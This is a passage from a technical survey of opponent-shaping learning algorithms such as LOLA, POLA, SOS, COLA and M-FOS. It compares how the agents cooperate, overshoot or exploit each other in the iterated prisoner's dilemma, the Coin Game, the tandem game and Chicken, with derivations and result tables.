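That drop is larger than it looks in percentages. Picking up a coin of the agent's own colour adds 1 point to the pair's total, and picking up one of the other colour subtracts 1. The pair therefore gains an average of 0 points per coin when 50% of the coins match the agent's colour, 0.6 at 80% and 0.2 at 60%, so having to infer the parameters removed about two thirds of the benefit of cooperating.

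These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues report that the original code always broke ties in favour of the red agent, a bug that they say makes the results irreproducible. In their corrected version, where two agents that reach a coin together both collect it, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. Zhao and colleagues tried eight values for the opponent's assumed learning rate, and none worked. They also used the DiCE estimator, shorter episodes and a larger network, so the bug may not fully explain the difference in results.

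### The same policies in other coordinates

Zhao and colleagues represented policies for the prisoner's dilemma in three ways. They used the original five numbers, the change of coordinates that stopped LOLA from learning tit-for-tat, and a small neural network that outputs the five probabilities. The table gives the average probability of cooperating after 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to the original ones. The POLA rows use a simplified version of the method called outer POLA.

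| Method and form of policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the opponent cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, five numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed coordinates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, five numbers | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
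| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| POLA, changed coordinates | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In the changed coordinates, LOLA agents cooperate only after the opponent has exploited them, which is roughly the worst time to cooperate. The likely cause is a parameter that raises cooperation in that situation and, with twice the weight, lowers it in the other four. An agent under pressure to defect in those four situations will raise this parameter, which also makes it cooperate after being exploited. This policy barely lowers the agents' rewards when they play each other, because two agents that defect in the other four situations almost never exploit a cooperator.

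When LOLA agents used neural network policies, their success depended on how much they gained from cooperating. Zhao and colleagues varied this gain with a factor f. Each cooperator gives up 1, and each agent receives f/2 for every cooperator. The game is a dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 corresponds to the original payoffs. After mutual cooperation, LOLA agents cooperated again only 3% of the time at f = 1.1, compared with 97% at f = 1.6. POLA agents did so at least 99% of the time at both settings.

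### Penalising changes in behaviour

POLA's remedy starts from another way to write a gradient step. Suppose that an agent has the parameter v and that the slope of its loss there is g. The ordinary step to v − αg is also the x that minimises

g(x − v) + (x − v)²/(2α)

The first part approximates the change in the loss by a straight line, and the second penalises distance from the old parameter. Both depend on the coordinates in which the agent stores its policy.

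POLA keeps the actual loss and penalises changes in behaviour, so agent 1 solves two nested problems:

θ₁′ = the θ that minimises L₁(θ, θ₂′(θ)) + β₁ D(π₁, π_θ)

θ₂′(θ) = the φ that minimises L₂(θ, φ) + β₂ D(π₂, π_φ)

D measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically. The weights β₁ and β₂ limit how much each agent's behaviour can change in one update. The second line is agent 1's prediction of agent 2's response. Because θ₂′ depends on θ, agent 1's update still accounts for its influence on that response, so POLA remains a shaping method.

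Zhao and colleagues tested two approximations of POLA. Outer POLA, the version in the table above, needs exact losses. It predicts an ordinary gradient step for the opponent and uses repeated small steps only to solve agent 1's own problem. POLA-DiCE works from sampled episodes and approximates both problems with a fixed number of gradient steps. With a single step for agent 1 and no penalties, POLA-DiCE is the same as LOLA-DiCE.

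Outer POLA found reciprocal policies in all three forms, though not perfect tit-for-tat. Its network agents cooperate 99% of the time after both players have cooperated, and still cooperate 45% of the time after the opponent has exploited them. A defection therefore makes them less likely to cooperate in the next round, by 54 percentage points. For agents that respond only to the opponent's last move, the drop needed to deter defection is about 52 points. The comparison is rough, because these agents also respond to their own last move and the figures are averages over runs, but it suggests that some of them barely deterred defection.

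Zhao and colleagues also kept the agent's own policy as five numbers and varied only the form of the opponent model. When they changed the model's coordinates, LOLA agents cooperated 23% of the time after mutual cooperation, whereas POLA agents always did. But LOLA worked well when the model was a neural network. They suspect that the form of the opponent's policy matters less than the form of the agent's own because the opponent's predicted step is usually just towards defection, while the agent's own update has to lead to reciprocity and is more sensitive.

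### POLA in larger games

With POLA-DiCE, Zhao and colleagues moved to policies that depend on the whole history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, over ten runs, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other but defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA agents trained together sometimes learned to reciprocate and often to defect unconditionally. In the Coin Game, POLA agents playing each other each scored close to the maximum of one third of a point per step, and they again stopped cooperating with an opponent that took every coin.

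POLA needs a lot of simulated play. In the Coin Game, each update used 200 steps for agent 1, and each step required three batches of 2,000 episodes, so one update used 1.2 million episodes. Zhao and colleagues compared POLA with LOLA after equal numbers of agent 1's steps, so POLA used only 1.5 times as many episodes as LOLA. One run took about a day on a single graphics processor.

POLA agents also learned to reciprocate when they had to infer the opponent's policy, though slightly less well in the Coin Game. But each agent could observe 400,000 episodes between updates while the other's policy stayed fixed, and few real opponents would go that long without changing their policy.

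Lee and colleagues' tournament gave agents much less data to learn from. A version of POLA with inferred policies observed one match of 20 rounds per update and made 50 updates. Playing copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.06 on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, while LOLA scored 0.43. A coding error is unlikely to explain the low score, since Lee and colleagues' code for outer POLA matched the original almost exactly. The scores are averages over all 50 matches, so slow learning lowers them, as do bad final policies. Against a naive learner, the same version of POLA earned 3.75 points a round while its opponent earned 1.26, so an agent trained with POLA will not necessarily cooperate with every opponent.

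In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in the policies that POLA learns even with full access. They trained POLA agents on the Coin Game with Zhao and colleagues' published code, then froze them. Two copies playing each other averaged 0.23 points per step each, compared with 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that takes every coin, a POLA agent averaged −0.03, compared with −0.31 for an unconditional cooperator, so the POLA agent did retaliate.

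They then tested the frozen agents against Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and picks the move with the best results. The search earned more by taking some of the POLA agent's coins than it would have by cooperating throughout. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to POLA's short horizon. During training, a POLA agent accounts for only a few of its opponent's learning steps, so it may never learn to deter an opponent that keeps optimising. They trained their own agents against a network that approximates the best reply to any given policy, and the search did best against those agents by cooperating.

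## Why do two steering agents overshoot, and does modelling each other correctly cure it?

When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner, and in some games both end up worse off than two naive learners would. Letcher and colleagues built a small game where this happens, traced the failure to the shaping term, and proposed a fix. Willi and colleagues then tested whether the agents fail because they model each other wrongly, and found that correcting the model does not remove the problem.

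### Stable fixed points

To say that two agents overshoot, we need to know where they should have stopped. Not every Nash equilibrium will do, because some are bad places to stop. Suppose both agents have the loss xy, where agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y. At x = y = 0, neither agent can lower its loss alone, because the product stays at 0 if only one number changes. But if one agent keeps raising its number while the other keeps lowering its own, both losses fall without limit.

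Letcher and colleagues therefore aim for stable fixed points, which meet two conditions. Every agent's own gradient is zero, and the game's matrix of second derivatives, H, is positive semi-definite. Each row of H records how one entry of the agents' own gradients changes with everybody's parameters:

H = [ ∇₁∇₁L₁, ∇₁∇₂L₁ ; ∇₂∇₁L₂, ∇₂∇₂L₂ ]

Positive semi-definite means that vᵀHv is never negative for any displacement v of the parameters. After a small displacement, gradient descent then does not, overall, move the agents further in that direction. For the shared loss xy, the displacement (1, −1) gives −2, so the origin fails the test. In matching pennies, vᵀHv is zero for every displacement, so the balanced point passes.

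At a stable fixed point, ∇₁L₁ and ∇₂L₂ are both zero. The anticipation term is a multiple of ∇₂L₂, so it is also zero. But the shaping term, −η (∇₁∇₂L₂) ∇₂L₁, can be nonzero because it depends on ∇₂L₁, the effect of agent 2's parameters on agent 1's loss. In zero-sum games and games of pure common interest, ∇₂L₁ is a multiple of ∇₂L₂, so the shaping term is zero too. In other games, a LOLA agent will generally move away from a stable fixed point even if it could not reduce its loss by moving alone.

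### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two riders who sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. Rider 1 pedals with force x and rider 2 with force y, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Let s = x + y. Each rider's gradient with respect to their own force is 2(s − 1), so every pair of forces with s = 1 is a fixed point. All four entries of H are 2, so vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)² ≥ 0 and all these fixed points are stable. The riders' mean loss is s(s − 1), which is 0 when s = 1. They could do better if both pedalled more gently, since the mean loss reaches its minimum of −0.25 at s = 0.5.

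Shaping instead pushes both riders to pedal harder. At s = 1, rider 1's loss rises with y, so rider 1 would benefit if rider 2 eased off. If rider 1 pedals harder, rider 2's gradient increases, and gradient descent makes rider 2 ease off. The shaping term is −4ηs, or −0.4 at s = 1 with a look-ahead rate of η = 0.1, and it pushes rider 1 to pedal harder. The same reasoning applies to rider 2.

With all three terms, each rider's LOLA gradient is

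2(s − 1) − 4η(s − 1) − 4ηs

which is zero at s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). For η = 0.1 this gives s = 4/3 and a mean loss of 4/9. Exact LOLA, without the Taylor approximation, does slightly better and rests at s = 1.3125, with a mean loss of 0.41. At s = 4/3, each LOLA agent predicts that the other will reduce its force by 0.067 at the next step. Neither ever does, and neither agent corrects its prediction. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

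The same behaviour helps a LOLA learner against a naive one. If only rider 1 uses LOLA and both learning rates are 0.1, a short calculation shows that s settles at 1.125. Rider 1 then raises x by 0.025 at every step, and rider 2 lowers y by 0.025, exactly as rider 1 predicts. Rider 1's loss falls by 0.05 a step and rider 2's rises by the same amount, without limit.

A smaller look-ahead rate reduces the overshoot, but Letcher and colleagues, who use the same rate for learning and look-ahead, point out that it also slows learning. A larger rate increases the overshoot. As η approaches 0.25, the resting point moves off to infinity, and above 0.25 two LOLA agents do not settle.

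### LookAhead's guarantee and its price

In the tandem game, LookAhead's gradient is 2(1 − 2η)(s − 1), which is zero exactly where it should be, at s = 1.

Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that, in any differentiable game with any number of players, LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough, the learning rate is small enough and H is invertible at that point. Close to that point, each update multiplies the agents' displacement by a fixed matrix, and the proof shows that repeated multiplication shrinks the displacement to zero. In matching pennies, for example, a LookAhead step multiplies the squared distance from the balanced point by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 for any learning rate α below 1. They also prove that, from a random start, LookAhead almost never converges to a strict saddle, which is a fixed point from which some displacements grow, such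 as the origin of the shared loss xy.

The invertibility condition excludes cases that second derivatives cannot settle. For example, a single agent with the loss x³ satisfies both conditions for a stable fixed point at x = 0, yet it can lower its loss by moving left. The tandem game's H is not invertible either, because its fixed points form a line, so the theorem does not cover the game that motivated it. This gap hardly matters for LookAhead, since the gradient above settles the question directly.

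Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, had already proved local convergence for LookAhead and two other methods, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment. Such results don't cover agents that start far from the point of convergence, and some games have no suitable point to converge to. Letcher's *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) contains a two-player market game with no Nash equilibrium. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, ran naive learners and exact LOLA agents on this game, and both ended up circling indefinitely.

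In exchange for stability, LookAhead loses any way to encourage reciprocity, so its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues wanted to keep LOLA's cooperation and LookAhead's guarantee. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1:

gradient = own gradient + anticipation term + p × shaping term

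This is LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. A constant value in between would reduce the fault but not remove it. For instance, at p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the riders in the tandem game would settle at s = 1.14. SOS instead recalculates p at every step using two criteria.

Let ξ be the list of all agents' own gradients, ξ₀ the list of their LookAhead gradients, and S the list of their shaping terms. The first criterion compares S with ξ₀:

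- If S · ξ₀ is zero or positive, shaping does not oppose LookAhead, and p₁ = 1.
- If S · ξ₀ is negative, p₁ is the smaller of 1 and a‖ξ₀‖² / |S · ξ₀|, where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

The first criterion prevents the shaping term from cancelling the LookAhead gradient, so the agents cannot stop at a point that LookAhead would leave. The second criterion fades out shaping near fixed points. If the length of ξ is below a threshold b, also between 0 and 1, then p₂ = ‖ξ‖², and otherwise p₂ = 1. SOS uses the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

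Suppose the riders start at LOLA's resting point, s = 4/3, with a = b = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Each rider's LookAhead gradient is 0.533 and its shaping term is −0.533, so the two cancel and LOLA stops there. The first criterion gives p₁ = 0.5, and the second gives p₂ = 1 because the length of ξ is 0.94. SOS therefore halves the shaping term, the gradient becomes 0.267, and both riders ease off. By s = 1.1, p₁ has fallen to 0.18 and p₂ to 0.08, so little shaping remains, and it goes to zero as s approaches 1.

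The theorems follow from this fading. Near a fixed point, p equals ‖ξ‖², which shrinks so fast that SOS behaves like LookAhead and inherits its local convergence and avoidance of strict saddles. Letcher and colleagues also prove that, for small learning rates, SOS can converge only to fixed points of the game. These results hold for any a and b, but they assume that every agent uses SOS. Both criteria use all the agents' gradients to compute a single p that the agents share. A self-interested agent has a reason not to comply, because a LOLA agent that keeps shaping in the tandem game gains if its partner doesn't shape.

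Over 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS had a mean loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. Over 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average losses close to the cooperative value of 1. Naive learning, LookAhead, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment mostly led to defection.

The prisoner's dilemma result depends partly on the settings. Letcher and colleagues chose a small threshold, b = 0.1, so that the agents would keep shaping and not settle at a poor stable fixed point. They also used a learning rate of 1, while the theorems cover only sufficiently small rates. Cooperation thus seems to depend on shaping the opponent early, while gradients are still large, whereas the guarantee applies once shaping has stopped. The theorems do not establish which stable fixed point the agents will reach.

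Letcher and colleagues also trained a generator and a discriminator on data that formed several separate clusters. Naive learners failed to cover the clusters, and LookAhead covered them very slowly. LOLA and SOS both succeeded within 8,000 steps, but LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 steps, while SOS did not.

### The hypothesis of a mistaken model

SOS suppresses the shaping term where it causes trouble, but each agent still wrongly assumes that the other is not shaping. Letcher's 2018 thesis suggested that this false assumption caused the trouble. If each LOLA agent modelled the other as shaping too, it might stop predicting that the other would give way.

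One way to correct the picture is to add levels, as Foerster and colleagues did with second-order LOLA, and to continue to third order and beyond. Willi and colleagues write the whole sequence as a recursion. If hₙ,₁ and hₙ,₂ are the two agents' updates at order n, then

hₙ₊₁,₁ = −η ∇₁[ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + hₙ,₂) ]

and likewise for agent 2. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. If the updates approach a limit as n grows, Willi and colleagues call the limit infinite-order LOLA.

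At the limit, adding another level changes nothing, so each agent's assumption about the other is true. Willi and colleagues call this property consistency. Two update rules f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for all parameters,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₁[ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂)) ]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −η ∇₂[ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂) ]

The derivative in the first equation includes the effect of θ₁ on f₂, so agent 1 still shapes agent 2, but it now uses the rule agent 2 actually follows. Willi and colleagues prove that infinite-order LOLA is consistent if both the updates and their derivatives converge.

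LOLA updates do not always converge as the order increases. In the tandem game with η = 1, the update at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s). At the stable fixed points, where s = 1, a naive learner does not change its force, while a LOLA agent adds 4, a second-order agent adds 12 and a third-order agent adds 28. Each order also requires one more derivative than the last.

### Learning a consistent update

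Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), solves the two equations directly. Each agent's update rule is a neural network that takes both agents' parameters as input and outputs a step. Training samples random pairs of parameters, measures how far the two sides of each consistency equation differ, and adjusts both networks to reduce this difference, called the consistency loss. The two agents then use the trained networks' updates to learn the game. Training needs only second derivatives, however high an order of mutual modelling the solution represents.

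In the tandem game, Willi and colleagues compared squared consistency losses at 1,000 random points:

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Third-order LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

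Adding levels helps at low rates and makes things worse at high ones. In this game the boundary is η = 0.375, calculated by hand from the recursion. (The same calculation gives the third-order column's values at second order, so that column's label is probably off by one.) COLA's losses are practically zero at every rate.

COLA trains both agents' update rules together, with full access to both losses. This makes the rules consistent with each other, but if an agent trained its networks alone, its opponent might have reached a different solution.

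### Competitive gradient descent

If an earlier claim had been right, nobody would have needed neural networks to find the limit. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed that two agents update by solving a small game at every step. The small game approximates the real one near the current parameters, including how the two agents' steps interact, and penalises large steps. Its only Nash equilibrium gives the update:

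Δθ₁ = −η (∇₁L₁ + (∇₁∇₂L₁) Δθ₂)

Δθ₂ = −η (∇₂L₂ + (∇₂∇₁L₂) Δθ₁)

One can solve these equations with a single matrix inverse, or approximate the solution by a series. The series starts from naive steps and repeatedly substitutes each agent's latest step into the other's equation. Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that the first correction matches LOLA and that further terms give higher-order LOLA. If that were right, competitive gradient descent would be a formula for infinite-order LOLA.

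Willi and colleagues prove that competitive gradient descent (CGD) does not recover higher-order LOLA. In CGD's small game, each agent responds to the other's step but treats it as given, so the equations contain no derivative of Δθ₂ with respect to θ₁. Substituting a naive step for Δθ₂ in the first equation gives LookAhead, and the full series gives higher-order LookAhead. Schäfer and Anandkumar's mistake is understandable because they proved their convergence results for zero-sum games, where LOLA as first published does coincide with LookAhead.

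In Schäfer and Anandkumar's comparison, competitive gradient descent converged in matching pennies with both losses multiplied by 6 and a step size of 0.2, while every other method diverged. But Willi and colleagues found that competitive gradient descent leads to mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, even at a high look-ahead rate.

### Consistent agents still overshoot

The tandem game is simple enough to solve the consistency equations by hand. The following worked check uses η = 0.1 and looks for solutions in which both riders have the same update, f = as + b. If rider 2 makes this update, rider 1's predicted loss is

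((1 + a)s + b)² − 2x

Its derivative with respect to x is 2(1 + a)((1 + a)s + b) − 2. Consistency requires −0.1 times this derivative to equal as + b for every s. Matching the coefficients of s, and then the constants, gives

a = −0.2(1 + a)²

b = 0.2 − 0.2(1 + a)b

The first equation simplifies to a² + 7a + 1 = 0, which has two roots:

| Root | a | b | Resting point s | Mean loss there | Effect of one update on the distance from rest |
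|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.146 | 0.171 | 1.171 | 0.20 | multiplies it by 0.71 |
| Second | −6.854 | −1.171 | −0.171 | 0.20 | multiplies it by −12.7 |

Two different pairs of update rules are therefore consistent. Agents that use the second root move further from its resting point with each update, unless they start exactly there. Agents that use the first root converge to s = 1.17, where their mean loss is 0.20 instead of 0.

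The algebra also shows why a correct model does not help. At a resting point the update is zero, and the consistency equation reduces to (1 + a)s = 1. The riders could rest at s = 1 only if a were 0, meaning that neither responded to the other's force. But consistent riders do respond: if rider 1 pedals harder by 1, rider 2's update falls by 0.146. Rider 1 correctly predicts this response, so it pedals harder than it would against a partner whose force stayed fixed.

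Comparing the four methods at the same rate separates the effect of the model from the effect of steering:

| | Models the other as naive | Models the other's actual step |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts without steering** | LookAhead: s = 1, mean loss 0 | Competitive gradient descent: s = 1, mean loss 0 |
| **Predicts and steers** | Exact LOLA: s = 1.31, mean loss 0.41 | Consistent updates: s = 1.17, mean loss 0.20 |

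Modelling each other correctly roughly halves the damage, but only removing the steering eliminates it. Willi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that, at any look-ahead rate, no linear consistent solution of the tandem game preserves more than one of the game's stable fixed points, and that one solution at η = 1 preserves none. In their experiments, COLA also failed to settle at the stable fixed points.

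Consistency also does not fix LOLA's timing error, since agent 1 still counts a response that comes only one step later. Willi and colleagues leave LOLA's remaining inconsistencies to future work.

### What consistency does improve

Consistent agents converge over a much wider range of look-ahead rates. In the tandem game, COLA converged at a rate of 0.8, where LOLA, higher-order LOLA and SOS did not. In matching pennies with losses xy and −xy, Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1. The linear consistent solution converges at every rate, and faster as the rate rises. At a rate of 2, one step cuts the squared distance from the equilibrium to about 6% of what it was.

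The agents may gain little from convergence alone. Repeating the worked check for other rates shows that the first root always converges in the tandem game, but to a point where the mean loss is exactly 2η. At η = 1, the riders reach s = 2 in one step and stay there, with a mean loss of 2.

The results are more encouraging in the Ultimatum game, where player 1 divides $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour, and player 2 can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. Every method Willi and colleagues tested learned the unequal division at a low look-ahead rate, but only COLA consistently learned the equal one at a high rate.

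In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA's agents earned close to the best possible total payoff at a look-ahead rate of 1. They learned a policy that Willi and colleagues describe as a noisy relative of tit-for-tat. At a rate of 0.03, all the methods led to defection.

It is doubtful that consistency explains this cooperation, because COLA did not come close to solving the consistency equations in the prisoner's dilemma. At the high rate, its consistency loss was 1.06, far below fourth-order LOLA's 381 but also far above the values in the tandem game. At the low rate, its loss was 0.16, worse than plain LOLA's 0.002. LOLA and SOS agents also cooperate in this game, and they do learn tit-for-tat.

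In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, both get −100. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA agents learned to swerve, as did agents trained with higher-order LOLA, competitive gradient descent and exact LOLA. Agents trained with SOS or the Taylor version of LOLA crashed. SOS's theorems concern small learning rates and starting points close to a stable fixed point, so they do not rule out its crashes here.

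### Two leaders and no follower

Levi and colleagues explain the failures in the tandem game and Chicken through the Stackelberg strategy, an older idea from game theory. A leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays its best reply, so the leader chooses the strategy that does best against that reply. LOLA approximates this calculation by replacing the follower's best reply with a single gradient step.

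When two agents both act as leaders, each expects the other to follow, and neither does. In Levi and colleagues' version of the tandem game, each rider chooses a force between −2 and 3. A leader picks 3 because the other rider's best reply is −2, which would give the leader a reward of 5. If both pick 3, each receives −30. In Chicken, a leader drives straight, expecting the other to swerve. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the outcome with two leaders is not a Nash equilibrium, and they argue that we should expect shapers that approximate leaders to fail against each other in most such games.

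Their remedy changes what the agent maximises and keeps its model of the other agent. Each agent still assumes that the other will reply selfishly, but it may choose its own strategy to maximise the smaller of the two rewards. In the tandem game, the rewards are as follows, with the row agent's first:

| | Other maximises its own reward | Other maximises the smaller reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximises its own reward** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
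| **Maximises the smaller reward** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better with the second objective, whichever of the two its partner uses. But against a partner that actually plays its best reply, the selfish objective is best by definition, so the right choice depends on the partner. Levi and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Function Search, chooses an objective by trial and error. It runs many complete learning episodes, resets the agents after each one, and gradually favours the objectives that brought the agent the highest final reward.

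Levi and colleagues tested the algorithm with exact LOLA in Chicken. Against a naive learner, it settled on the selfish objective and earned as much as exact LOLA alone. When two agents both used the algorithm, they abandoned that objective and avoided the crash. Exact LOLA agents without it crashed, although those of Willi and colleagues had not. Levi and colleagues assumed a learning rate of 25 for the opponent, while Willi and colleagues used 0.5, which may explain the difference. The search requires restarting after a crash, so it would have to run in simulation wherever a real crash would be harmful.

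## Can an agent steer a learner without its gradients?

Nearly every shaper described so far differentiates through a prediction of the opponent's next learning update. An agent doesn't need that prediction if it can watch the opponent learn, record the result, reset the opponent and try something else.

In the copying game, for example, agent 2 closes a tenth of the gap between y and x at each update. Suppose agent 1 holds x fixed for 100 updates, adds up its losses, resets y to 0 and repeats this with other values of x. The total is lowest at x = 0.94, whereas one-step LOLA settled at 0.50. The best value is slightly higher than the 0.91 found for an unlimited horizon because a higher x pulls y up sooner. Unlike a LOLA agent, agent 1 doesn't have to guess agent 2's learning rate or the coordinates in which agent 2 stores its number.

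### The meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built an algorithm called M-FOS on this idea. They define a meta-game in which a single step is a whole episode of the original game, followed by the opponent's update. A meta-policy chooses which policy agent 1 plays in each episode. Training runs as follows:

1. Both agents start with random policies.
2. They play an episode, and agent 1 records its loss.
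3. Agent 2 updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the meta-policy picks agent 1's policy for the next episode.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 100 times in the prisoner's dilemma. This sequence is one meta-episode.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to lower agent 1's total loss over the meta-episode, resets both agents and starts again.

Step 5 does not require a derivative of agent 2's update, only the ordinary policy gradient applied to whole meta-episodes. Let ω be the meta-policy's parameters, θ₁ᵗ and θ₂ᵗ the two agents' policies in episode t, and oᵗ what the meta-policy observes before that episode. Given what has happened so far, ω affects only the meta-policy's own choices and not how agent 2's rule responds to them, so the gradient of the expected total loss is

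average of (Σₜ L₁(θ₁ᵗ, θ₂ᵗ)) × (Σₜ ∇ log π_ω(θ₁ᵗ | oᵗ))

Agent 2's learning rule no longer appears in the gradient, so it can be any rule, even one that isn't differentiable. Agent 1's influence on agent 2 appears in the losses of later episodes, which multiply the log-probabilities of earlier choices. M-FOS therefore counts this influence when it takes effect, while LOLA counts it one step too early.

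The horizon can be long because the software need not store a computation graph that runs through agent 2's updates. But the method scores 100 choices with a single total, which makes the estimate noisy, and Lu and colleagues averaged over 4,096 meta-episodes at a time.

M-FOS still needs some access to the opponent. In games with a payoff table, its meta-policy takes both agents' five probabilities as input and outputs agent 1's next five. It works from observed play only in the Coin Game, where the meta-policy takes the previous episodes as input and outputs a list of numbers. A second network uses this list as an extra input when it chooses moves.

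### M-FOS against other learners

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each opponent, with two different optimisers. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The other was a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks at random and keeps the best. The table gives rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with M-FOS first:

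| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |

M-FOS exploits naive learners. In the same tournament, LOLA scored only −1.30 against a naive learner, which scored −1.52. A naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, but it scored less than that against M-FOS. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between plain defection and a policy that still rewards some cooperation. The learner changes its policy gradually, so it keeps cooperating for a while after M-FOS stops rewarding cooperation.

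M-FOS does not depend entirely on this delay. Lu and colleagues also trained it against an opponent that has access to M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply to it, and M-FOS still earned −0.71. It had learned to approximate extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping most of the gain for itself.

The result against LOLA is less secure. M-FOS exploits LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO the two cooperate. Lu and colleagues' main table shows only the exploitation because it reports the better optimiser for each pairing. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) also reports a tie, at −1.02 each. The genetic algorithm's result confirms Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that an adversary using global search could exploit LOLA, but a shaper trained by local gradients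 may not find the strategy.

In iterated matching pennies, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against naive learners and 0.19 against LOLA, which means it won about 60% of rounds. It repeatedly drew the opponent towards heads or tails and then played the winning reply. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues wrongly treated the game's two roles as interchangeable, which they say makes one baseline's figures meaningless. Their own table still includes M-FOS's 0.20 and 0.19.

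M-FOS lost to LOLA in Chicken, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After its first update, LOLA drives straight, while M-FOS by default starts from a random policy, so LOLA commits first. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.6. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.3 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.6 each. These scores are probably totals for a meta-episode of 256 steps. Replacing one PPO learner with M-FOS therefore raised the pair's combined score from 8.5 to 19.6, but the remaining PPO learner's score fell from 4.3 to −24.6, even though it learned to take more coins of its own colour.

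### Training partners and cooperation

Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without the endless levels of modelling that LOLA leads to, because neither contains a model of the other. But the result depends heavily on their initial policies, so Lu and colleagues used a schedule called meta-self-play. Each M-FOS agent begins by training only against naive learners, and the chance of meeting the other M-FOS agent gradually rises to 100%. The agents that earned −1.01 in the table were trained this way, and most of their policies were close to tit-for-tat.

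Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS with and without the schedule and found that its self-play score depended on its training partners. On their tournament's self-play scale from 0 to 1, M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners scored 0.005 in the prisoner's dilemma, which was nearly the worst score. M-FOS agents trained with meta-self-play were not in the tournament, but they scored 1.03, higher than any entrant. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also draws training partners from a mix of naive learners and other learning-aware agents.

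Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, also trains in a mixed population. It learns an update rule, a network that reads the agent's last match and outputs changes to the agent's five probabilities. Training uses the same kind of gradient as M-FOS and does not differentiate through any agent's learning. Once trained, DUOS takes as input only its own payoffs and the moves in its own matches.

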